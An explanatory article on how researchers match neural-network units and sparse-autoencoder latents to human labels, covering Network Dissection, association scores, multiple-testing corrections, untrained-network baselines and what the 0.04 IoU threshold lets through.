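# Chance matches, detection thresholds and untrained-network baselines when labelling the units of neural networks

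## What is a search for unit-label matches, and what can go wrong with it?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. Training starts with random weights (the multipliers that link one layer to the next) and adjusts them until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what the thousands or millions of intermediate numbers stand for. To understand a network, researchers often examine these numbers one at a time, looking for something a person would recognise, such as a number that rises whenever there is a dog in the picture. Computers now do most of this work by comparing every number with every entry in a long list of words and reporting the good matches.

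Such a search nearly always finds matches, but a given match may not be very informative about the network. Some matches occur by chance because the search tries so many pairs, and others would appear even if the network were untrained.

### Units, labels and scores

A unit is a scalar quantity inside the network, and its activation is its value on a particular input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of the input as a unit, such as a single neuron, a weighted sum of neurons, or a channel of a convolutional network (a small filter that slides across an image and gives one number at each position). A label is a property that people, or sometimes another model, have marked on the inputs, such as "dog", "striped" or "past tense".

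Running a network on a thousand inputs gives a list of a thousand activations for each unit. Each label also has a list of that length, with a 1 for every input that has the property and a 0 for every input that doesn't. An association score is a number that measures how well the two lists agree. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 published studies into this form, including some that seemed quite different, such as those that had crowd workers judge pictures and those that had language models guess activations.

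The choice of formula affects which label a unit gets. In their example there are six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three. If the score is the share of active pictures that carry the label, "animal" gets a perfect 1, the same as "pet". If it is instead the share of labelled pictures on which the unit is active, "dog" and "cat" get a perfect 1 as well as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures where unit and label are both present by the number where at least one of them is. It gives "pet" 3/3, "dog" 2/3, "animal" 3/6 and "cat" 1/3, so the right label, "pet", is the only one with a perfect score.

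Three other scores are common. The F1 score is twice the overlap divided by the summed sizes of the two sets, and it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Correlation uses the raw activations, so there is no need to choose a threshold for "active". AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the label has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

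### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the practice in its present form, which uses a data set instead of a person to label units. Before that, people looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and wrote down what the patches had in common, which is slow for a network with thousands of units.

They built that data set, Broden, by merging five existing image collections and adding colour names for every pixel. They reduced each label to an English word, merged synonyms, ignored distinctions like "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. Most labels are pixel masks, which mark the pixels that show the labelled thing, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

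| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, gives a total of 1,197 labels. The category counts add up to more than that, presumably because some words belong to two categories.

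The procedure takes one convolutional unit at a time. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map, the grid of numbers the unit produces across the image. It then pools the numbers from all positions in all images and finds the level T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Because the grid is coarser than the image, the procedure stretches it to the image's size by interpolation, then keeps the pixels where the stretched map is at least T. These pixels form a mask M, the region where the unit is unusually active.

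Each label has its own mask L, so the two can be laid over each other:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over the images that have at least one label from the same category as L, because an image that nobody annotated for materials gives no evidence about whether a unit matches "wood".

The last step is to name the unit. Bau and colleagues call it a detector for a label if the IoU exceeds 0.04, a cut-off they chose for comparing networks and did not derive from a statistical test. If several labels pass, they name the unit after the one with the highest IoU. They then summarise a layer by the number of different labels assigned to its units.

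The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 units. The search scores each unit against 1,197 candidate labels, which gives 256 × 1,197 = 306,432 scores. Each unit is then named after its best-scoring label.

The names are often sensible. Bau and colleagues showed raters fifteen highlighted patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names for units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Part of the gap arises because the method can only return words on its list. For one unit that people labelled "horizontal lines", the search returned "crosswalk".

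*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the search, which follows the same pattern with different details. It keeps the top 1% of activations, uses a separate vision model instead of human annotation to mark 1,825 labels, and computes the IoU on held-out images.

### The same search in language models

Most neurons in language models are active in several unrelated contexts, which makes them awkward to label. Researchers therefore tend to label the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active items from a dictionary much larger than the layer, and then to rebuild the original activity from those items. Each item is called a latent and is a unit in the sense above. For example, in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories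 in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared 17 part-of-speech labels, such as "noun" and "determiner", with the latents of an SAE that expands the 4,096 numbers in a layer of Llama-3-8B to 131,072 latents.

The study in this family most similar to Network Dissection is *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024). Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for amino-acid sequences, and obtained 10,420 latents per layer. They scored the latents against 433 labels from the protein database Swiss-Prot and kept the latents with an F1 above 0.5 on both an initial set of proteins and a held-out set. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons.

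They also had to adjust the score. One latent fired on just two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 1.1% when counted by amino acid but 100% when counted by domain. For images, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, start from the labels instead and pick the latent with the highest F1 for each human-annotated attribute. They warn that a bigger dictionary inflates the result simply by offering more candidates.

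Other searches do not use a fixed list of labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) record the activations of a model's latents over ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each latent, they show a second language model 40 short excerpts on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked. The second model writes a description, for example that the latent responds to words for returning or reversing direction. A scoring model then receives only the description and a mixture of excerpts, and must pick out those on which the latent is active. The latent's automated interpretability score measures how well the scoring model does this, and is often reported as an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million latents.

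Network Dissection tries 1,197 words per unit, so the number of comparisons is known. When a language model writes a free description instead, the number has no clear value, because the model has in effect chosen among all the sentences it might have written.

In 2025 and 2026, language models write most of the labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, includes descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026). The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) propose a description, test it and revise it. Careful protocols test a description on different texts from those used to write it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models also test each other's descriptions.

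### Three claims in one word

By definition, a unit is a "detector" if its score passed the threshold. Readers usually take the word to mean more, and they may read at least three separate claims into it. The first is that the association exists, so it would show up again in fresh data. The second is that training produced the association. The third is that the network uses it, so silencing the unit would change the network's output.

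In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied a scene classifier in which the search labelled unit 150 "airplane", with an IoU of 9%. To check whether the association was real, they applied a simple threshold to the unit's activation on images from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. The threshold separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the association is real.

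The ImageNet result is not evidence about whether training produced the unit, even though the classifier learned to tell airfields from hangars without ever receiving a label for airplanes. That evidence would have to come from an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, either those from initialization, before the first training step, or a set redrawn afterwards. Most people would guess that training produced a unit for something as specific as an airplane, and they would probably be right. The same guess is much less safe for "blue" or "striped".

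Showing that a network uses a unit requires an intervention. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units of the same layer to output zero and measured the network's remaining accuracy. Removing the four units (out of 512) that mattered most for "ski resort" cut accuracy on that scene from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. The four units had matched the labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

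A unit can match a label even if the network does not use it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for the latents that the small model Pythia-70M uses to choose "are" over "is" after a phrase like "the men in the park". They found more latents that mark plural nouns than latents that affect the verb when altered. The surplus latents match the label, but the verb does not depend on them. Similarly, probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a label from a whole layer's activity, can succeed by relying on information that the network never uses.

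### Chance matches and unlearned matches

A chance match is an association that appears in the sample examined but not in fresh data. If ten photographs in a collection are labelled "lighthouse" and eight of them happen to have grey skies, a unit that responds to grey skies will score well on "lighthouse". The match would disappear in another hundred photographs of lighthouses taken in all weathers. A search over a few hundred thousand unit-label pairs is bound to turn up some coincidences of this sort.

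An unlearned match holds in fresh data but also arises in networks that were never trained. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated their search, they found no latents for Swiss-Prot's biological labels, but hundreds of latents still matched individual amino acids. These matches will recur in new proteins because each amino acid enters the model as its own token, which produces a recognisable pattern of activity even in a scrambled network. A latent that picks out one amino acid is therefore an accurate detector, but it is not evidence that the model learned anything about biology.

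Standard statistical tests deal with chance matches. A test starts from a null hypothesis, an exact statement that nothing of interest is going on, which here usually means that the unit and label are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value that would be strong evidence for a single pair means little if it is the lowest of 300,000, so statisticians require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

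The classic warning about chance matches is a 2009 neuroscience study that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

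That correction does not address unlearned matches. The amino-acid latents really are related to their labels, so it is correct to reject the null hypothesis, and more data only makes the p-value smaller. The null hypothesis itself has to change from "unit and label are unrelated" to "the score is no higher than an untrained network would give". This change can alter the result. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 copies with random weights at any layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with SAE latents in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

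## How many matches should a large search produce by chance?

The dead-salmon experiment shows how quickly chance matches add up. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the fish photographs during a scan and analysed the results as they would a living volunteer's. A scan divides the head into small boxes called voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel separately for a stronger signal during the photographs than during the rests between them. Of the 8,064 voxels tested, 16 passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

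At that threshold, about 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen is twice that, but false positives tend to occur in clusters because neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, partly because standard processing blurs the image. When the team adjusted the threshold for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even with a permitted error rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%.

Every major software package for brain scans already offered the adjustment, but many studies didn't use it. In a longer article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 comparable papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 and 9 of 42 posters at one conference session had done so.

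### The count for one layer

The search of AlexNet's last convolutional layer covers 306,432 pairs of units and labels. If no unit were related to any label, about 306,432 × 0.05 ≈ 15,300 pairs would still pass at p < 0.05, or an average of 60 labels per unit. At the salmon study's threshold of 0.001, about 306 would pass.

Network Dissection names each unit after its best-scoring label rather than computing p-values, so it matters more how high the best score gets by chance. IoU is awkward for this calculation because its chance level depends on the label's size. Correlation is simpler and converts easily into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for unrelated data.

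If N scores are independent and each follows the normal curve, the probability that all of them stay below z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The typical (median) best score is the z at which this probability is one half:

1 − Φ(z) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N) ≈ 0.693 / N

For N = 1,197, the right-hand side is 0.00058, which corresponds to z = 3.25. (The mean is 3.29.) The correlation between two unrelated lists of length n has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so dividing z by the square root of the number of independent inputs converts it to a correlation. With 500 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.045.

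| Candidates searched | Typical best z-score | As a correlation, 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| 1,197 (one unit, all labels) | 3.25 | 0.15 |
| 306,432 (all units, all labels) | 4.59 | 0.21 |

In a layer of pure noise, the typical unit has a label that matches it with z = 3.25. Someone who tested only that unit and label would calculate a p-value of 0.0006 and think the match was real.

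The 500 inputs have to be independent. Five hundred photographs contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels mostly show the same thing, so the number of independent inputs is much closer to 500 than to the pixel count.

The normal curve also understates how often chance matches occur for units that are rarely active, such as most SAE latents. Suppose a latent is active on 5 of 500 inputs and a label applies to 10 of them. If the two coincide on two inputs, the correlation is 0.27 and z is 6.1. Under the normal curve, a z that high would occur by chance about once in two billion tries, but counting the possible overlaps directly gives a probability of 0.35%. In a search of 306,432 such pairs, more than a thousand would match at least this well by chance.

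### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni method keeps it at or below a chosen level α by using α/m as the p-value threshold for each of the m tests. For the AlexNet layer, with α = 0.05, that threshold is 0.05 / 306,432, or about 1.6 in 10 million. The method works even when the tests depend on each other, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of a false positive on each test.

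Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. It accepts the results before that one and does not accept the rest.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the j-th smallest with jα/m. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its limit, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. A threshold t lets through at most about m × t false positives. If j results pass, the false share is therefore at most about m × t / j, which is no more than α as long as t is at most jα/m.

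Here are ten invented p-values, with α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0380 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2700 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
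| 8 | 0.4100 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6600 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9300 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six results pass without any correction. Bonferroni accepts one, Holm accepts two and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts five. The fourth result has a p-value above its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg accepts it because it ranks before the fifth, which is within its limit.

Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, propose using the Benjamini-Hochberg method to screen large numbers of directions in a network's activity. They compare the task to genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes for a link to a disease and expect nearly all to be irrelevant. The method suits an inventory, such as a count of the detectors in a layer. If 1,000 of the AlexNet pairs passed, the threshold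 would be 0.00016, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and about 50 of the 1,000 would be false matches.

A paper that rests on a single unit needs the stricter family-wise guarantee, because a false discovery rate applies to the whole list and can be much higher in the part that interests the reader. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accepted pairs are obvious colour matches. The 50 false pairs may then all be among the other 100, in which case half of the detectors for concepts such as "airplane" and "staircase" are false. Each colour match also raises j and therefore the threshold, so more false pairs are accepted.

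### Correlated units and labels

The calculations so far treated the pairs as independent, but they are not. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, several units matched "airplane" and several matched "head". Labels also overlap. Testing two nearly identical units is hardly different from testing one, so the effective number of tests is smaller than the number of pairs.

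Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which stays at 15,300 for p < 0.05. It makes the number less predictable, because when one pair matches by chance, nearly identical pairs tend to match too. It also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary, as Bennett and colleagues point out for voxels. Correlation has only a modest effect on the best score. If the 306,432 pairs behaved like 30,000 independent ones, the typical best z-score would drop from 4.59 to 4.07.

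Nobody knows the effective number in advance. One way around this is to repeat the search many times with shuffled labels and compare the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled searches, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does for SAE latents.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a large class of positively dependent ones (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020, *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*). Tests of scene labels may not qualify, because a photograph of a kitchen can't also be a photograph of a beach, so a unit that scores well on one will tend to score worse on the other. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence, but for 306,432 tests it makes all the limits about 13 times stricter.

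### Why the winning score is too high

A measured score depends partly on how well the label matches the unit and partly on chance. Chance has usually raised the highest score, so that label's score will tend to fall in new data, even if the match is real. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The drop can be large. Suppose a unit is weakly related to most of the 1,197 labels, and its true correlations with them are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring them on 500 inputs adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.045. The measured correlations have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.067, and the highest will be around 3.25 × 0.067 ≈ 0.22. True differences between labels account for only 56% of the variance in the measured correlations, so the true correlation of the top label is on average 0.56 × 0.22 ≈ 0.12.

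The remedy is to choose the label on one set of inputs and score it on another. Chance patterns in the first set that raised the label's score don't affect its score on the second, so the second score is unbiased. This holds only if the researcher reports the second score for every unit, since dropping the units that scored badly would reintroduce selection bias.

Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for testing but also removes most of the tests, so the required correlation barely changes. With 500 inputs, a search of all 306,432 pairs requires a correlation of about 0.23 under Bonferroni's threshold. Choosing a label for each unit with 250 inputs leaves only 256 tests for the other 250, and these require a correlation of about 0.22. The drawback is that the choice of label is less reliable with 250 inputs than with 500.

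"Held-out" can mean that images were not used to train the network or that they were not used to choose the labels. In 2020, Bau and colleagues computed the IoU on images that were new to the network, but they used the same images to choose each unit's label and to score it, so the winner's curse still applies. The effect is probably small for common things like sky and larger for labels that appear in only a few images. Their test of the "airplane" unit on ImageNet is a proper check because they did not use those images to choose the label. They also used separate images when they removed units from the network, ranking the units by importance on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on validation images.

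When a match is strong and the sample is large, the match may score about the same on held-out data as on the data used to find it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a latent that separates two kinds of event in a particle detector. Its AUROC was 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on held-out data.

### Searching formulas instead of single labels

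Many units respond to several things, and no single label fits them well. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore let the search combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the image classifier ResNet-18. For each unit, they started from 1,105 single labels and kept the ten with the highest IoU. They then extended each of the ten with further labels, kept the ten best results, and repeated this, allowing up to ten labels per formula.

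The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for the longest formulas. Unit 106 had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its longest formula had an IoU of 0.17 and listed sports grounds, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields.

That is a more convincing description of the unit, but the rise in the score is weak evidence for it. The longer search includes every single label as a formula of length one, so its best score on the same data can't be lower. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single labels with formulas of up to three labels in four networks, and the formulas had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in each. Mu and Andreas report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the increase in the mean, but this means little because the mean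 could not have decreased.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of candidates. With L labels, c connectives and at most n labels per formula, it is

Σ cᵏ⁻¹ × L(L − 1)…(L − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to n

With 1,105 labels, three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT) and up to three labels per formula, there are 12.1 billion possible formulas per unit. If all their scores were independent, the best would typically reach z = 6.4 by chance. Because many of the formulas are equivalent or nearly equivalent, the true figure is somewhere between 3.2, the figure for single labels, and 6.4.

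The IoU is also easy to raise while it is low. La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite it as the overlap divided by the sum of the unit's active area and the labelled area where the unit is inactive. So joining a new, non-overlapping label with OR increases the score whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels under that label is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, the unit has to be active on only one in 18 of the new label's pixels. A label that occurs in a handful of images can meet that condition because the unit happens to be active on it in one of them.

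Makinwa and colleagues also measured the share of images containing the described thing in which the unit is active on it. By this measure, the single label did better than the formula for 56% of ResNet-18's units and 38% of AlexNet's. That shows how much the ranking depends on the IoU, but this measure doesn't penalize a unit for being active everywhere. It also uses the same images as the search, so it can't separate luck from real improvement. To show a real improvement, the formula would have to beat the single label on held-out images.

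Reading the formulas also doesn't show whether a match is due to chance. Mu and Andreas interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. They may well be right, but a person can find a common feature in most sets of three objects.

The ten-at-a-time search doesn't reliably find the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that always does, and found that the ten-at-a-time search had missed the best formula in 10–40% of cases where labels overlap. On the same data, their algorithm's scores are therefore always at least as high.

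### Corrections in recent studies

Researchers in this field have already used corrections for multiple testing. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to tests on clusters of neurons. But the original Network Dissection used a fixed cut-off, and Enkhbayar complained in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025) that researchers still picked SAE latents by arbitrary thresholds or because they looked interpretable.

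Enkhbayar instead gives each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no direct link to the label. A regression then predicts the label from the real latents and the knockoffs together. Enkhbayar sets the threshold by counting how often a knockoff is more useful to the prediction than its original, which shows how often a useless variable does so by chance. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, looking for those that help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 passed.

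The method tests whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so a latent that closely tracks sentiment can fail because another latent does the same. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in concluding that the 75% of latents that failed are noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee for the 129 also requires an accurate model of how the latents are distributed, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero.

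Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that are unusually active when the small language model GPT-2 makes mistakes. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It failed on 61 of 300 sentences. The search covered 24,576 latents, about 1,200 of which would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. After Holm's correction for multiple testing, 146 remained significant. They chose Holm's method over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to read the description of every latent that passed, and each false positive would encourage a false explanation.

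The top latent has a public description about cryptographic keys, and it was active almost only on sentences in which John gives away "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences but only 19 of the other 255, so the wrong sense of "keys" seemed to be causing the errors. However, silencing the latent lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five repeats of the search with random sets of sentences, GPT-2 had trouble with "keys" every time, but this latent came first only once. The top ten latents had almost equal scores, so small differences between samples determined which came first. Holm's method protects against calling an unrelated latent related, but not against picking the wrong one from a group of related latents.

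Two studies from October 2026 separate selection from evaluation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini-Hochberg method within each task, and measured the effects of altering those latents on 1,755 other prompts. A high rank did not guarantee a large effect. In one example, silencing the top latent barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", while silencing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

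*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses separate data to train the SAEs, to match latents with words, and to test whether removing a latent harms the model's predictions of the matched word more than its other predictions. A latent passes if z > 1.96, with no correction for the number of latents. Chance should let through about 2.5% of the 405 latents tested, or ten, but about 180 passed, so the lack of a correction is not a serious problem here. Among control latents that were about equally active, only about two passed.

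## What does a detection threshold let through?

Instead of p-values, Network Dissection relies on two fixed thresholds, the top 0.5% of activations and an IoU above 0.04.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues gave one argument for the IoU threshold of 0.04, which is that other thresholds change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. Zhou and colleagues repeated this argument in the longer version of the paper.

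That is a reasonable defence of the paper's comparisons between networks. It doesn't support the claim that a given unit detects airplanes, which could be true at a threshold of 0.04 and false at 0.10 even if every network kept its rank. It also doesn't support any particular number of detectors in a layer, since that number changes with the threshold. And it applies only to the IoU threshold, not to the 0.5%.

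### What an IoU of 0.04 amounts to

Let q be the share of pixels on which the unit is active, here 0.005, and c the share that the label covers. If unit and label are unrelated, they overlap on a share qc of the pixels, so

chance IoU = qc / (q + c − qc)

The chance IoU rises with c but never exceeds q. Even for a label that covered every pixel, it would be only 0.005, an eighth of the threshold.

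The IoU is highest when the smaller of the two areas lies entirely inside the larger:

highest possible IoU = min(q, c) / max(q, c)

A perfect score of 1 is therefore possible only for a label that covers exactly 0.5% of the pixels. The highest possible score falls to 0.04 when the label covers either 12.5% or 0.02% of the pixels. Labels that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% can never pass the threshold, however closely a unit follows them.

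For labels in between, an IoU of t requires an overlap of t(q + c) / (1 + t). Dividing this by q gives the share of the unit's active area that must lie on the label, and dividing it by c gives the share of the label that the unit must cover.

| Label's share of pixels | Chance IoU | Highest possible IoU | Active area needed on the label | Part of the label needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 4.0% | 100% |
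| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 0.04 | 100% | 4.0% |

If a label covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes with 7.7% of its active area on the label. That is 15 times the share expected by chance, so with thousands of images the association is almost certainly real. But the label describes the unit poorly, because the other 92% of the active area lies outside it. With plenty of images, the threshold therefore keeps out chance matches but lets through many associations that are real but weak.

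### The same number for colours, textures and scenes

Here c is the label's share of the pixels in the images annotated for its category, not in the whole data set, which makes the threshold much stricter for some categories than for others. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and a unit needs 74% of its active area on a colour that common to pass. A few common colours probably cover more than 12.5% and so can't have detectors. If the 47 textures divide their images about equally, each covers 2.1%, and a unit needs 20% of its active area on one to pass. If the 468 scenes do the same, each covers 0.2%, and a unit needs 5.5%.

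Some labels are harder to match than others, which makes comparisons between categories unreliable. If a layer has more scene detectors than colour detectors, part of the difference may come from the threshold. Comparisons between networks are mostly unaffected, since each label is equally hard to match in all of them.

Restricting the images also changes q, because the 0.5% applies to the whole data set. The texture photographs come from a separate collection, and a unit that responds to strong repeated contrast might be active on 3% of their pixels. The chance IoU for an average texture would then be 0.013 instead of 0.004. The unit would pass as a detector for "striped" if 6.6% of its active area were on striped images, which is about three times the share expected by chance. A unit active on the usual 0.5% of pixels would need more than nine times the chance share.

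Rare labels, some with only ten images, are a separate problem. A scene label with ten of the roughly 17,800 images annotated for scenes covers 0.06% of the pixels, so a unit has to be active on 38% of the area of those ten images to pass. Random noise would hardly ever reach that level, but ten images can easily share something besides the scene, and a unit that responds to it could pass.

Bau and colleagues kept the 4% cut-off in their 2020 paper, but it is easier to pass than in the 2017 paper because they doubled q by switching to the top 1% of activations. The highest chance IoU rises to 0.01, and a label can cover up to 25% of the pixels and still reach the cut-off. For a label that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit needs 23% of its active area on the label, down from 42%.

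### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the 4% IoU threshold "surprisingly low" and complains that Bau and colleagues never explain it. Freiesleben notes that even their best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass the threshold, and about three quarters of the labels match no unit. By contrast, up to 37 units match "airplane".

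The complaint about the missing explanation is fair, but the raw percentages make the matches look worse than they are. For a label that covers 5% of the pixels, no unit can have an IoU above 0.10, so 0.04 is 40% of the maximum. For a label that covers 1.7%, the maximum is 0.30. The coarse grid also lowers scores. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a unit has 13 × 13 positions, each covering 0.6% of the image, which is too coarse to trace the outline of a lamp. Freiesleben's objection is strongest for labels that cover around 0.5% of the pixels, because the maximum there is high and 0.04 is a low score.

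A unit with a low IoU can also discriminate well. The "airplane" unit from the 2020 study had an IoU of only 9% but a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, although airplanes make up just two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit is right 85.6% of the time on both groups and all classes are equally common, only about 1.2% of the images that activate it above the threshold show an airplane.

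### False alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured false alarms directly in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded how about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. For each unit, they looked for the class and threshold with the highest "informedness", the share of the class's images above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it.

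The best unit had an informedness of 0.91, for monarch butterflies, so it was above its threshold for at least 91% of the butterflies and at most 9% of the other images. But the set contained only 1,241 butterflies, and 9% of the other images is about 65,000. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarch butterflies, though their figures for informedness and class size imply slightly less, 98% at most. The lowest share of images from other classes that they found for any unit was 96%.

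A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more images of the object. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. That would easily satisfy an older rule, under which a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same thing. Yet those 59 were only 5% of the butterfly images, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all.

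Gale and colleagues conclude that none of these units should be called an object detector. They admit that this is partly a question of terminology, and suggest one reasonable minimum, which is that at some threshold a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

The second half of that standard depends heavily on the mix of images in the collection. If half the pictures were butterflies, fewer than one in ten of the images above the best unit's threshold would be false alarms, even though the unit itself would be the same. Someone who wanted to use the unit to find butterflies in a large archive would need the 98% figure. Informedness is the better guide to whether the unit's activity has much to do with butterflies, and 0.91 is high.

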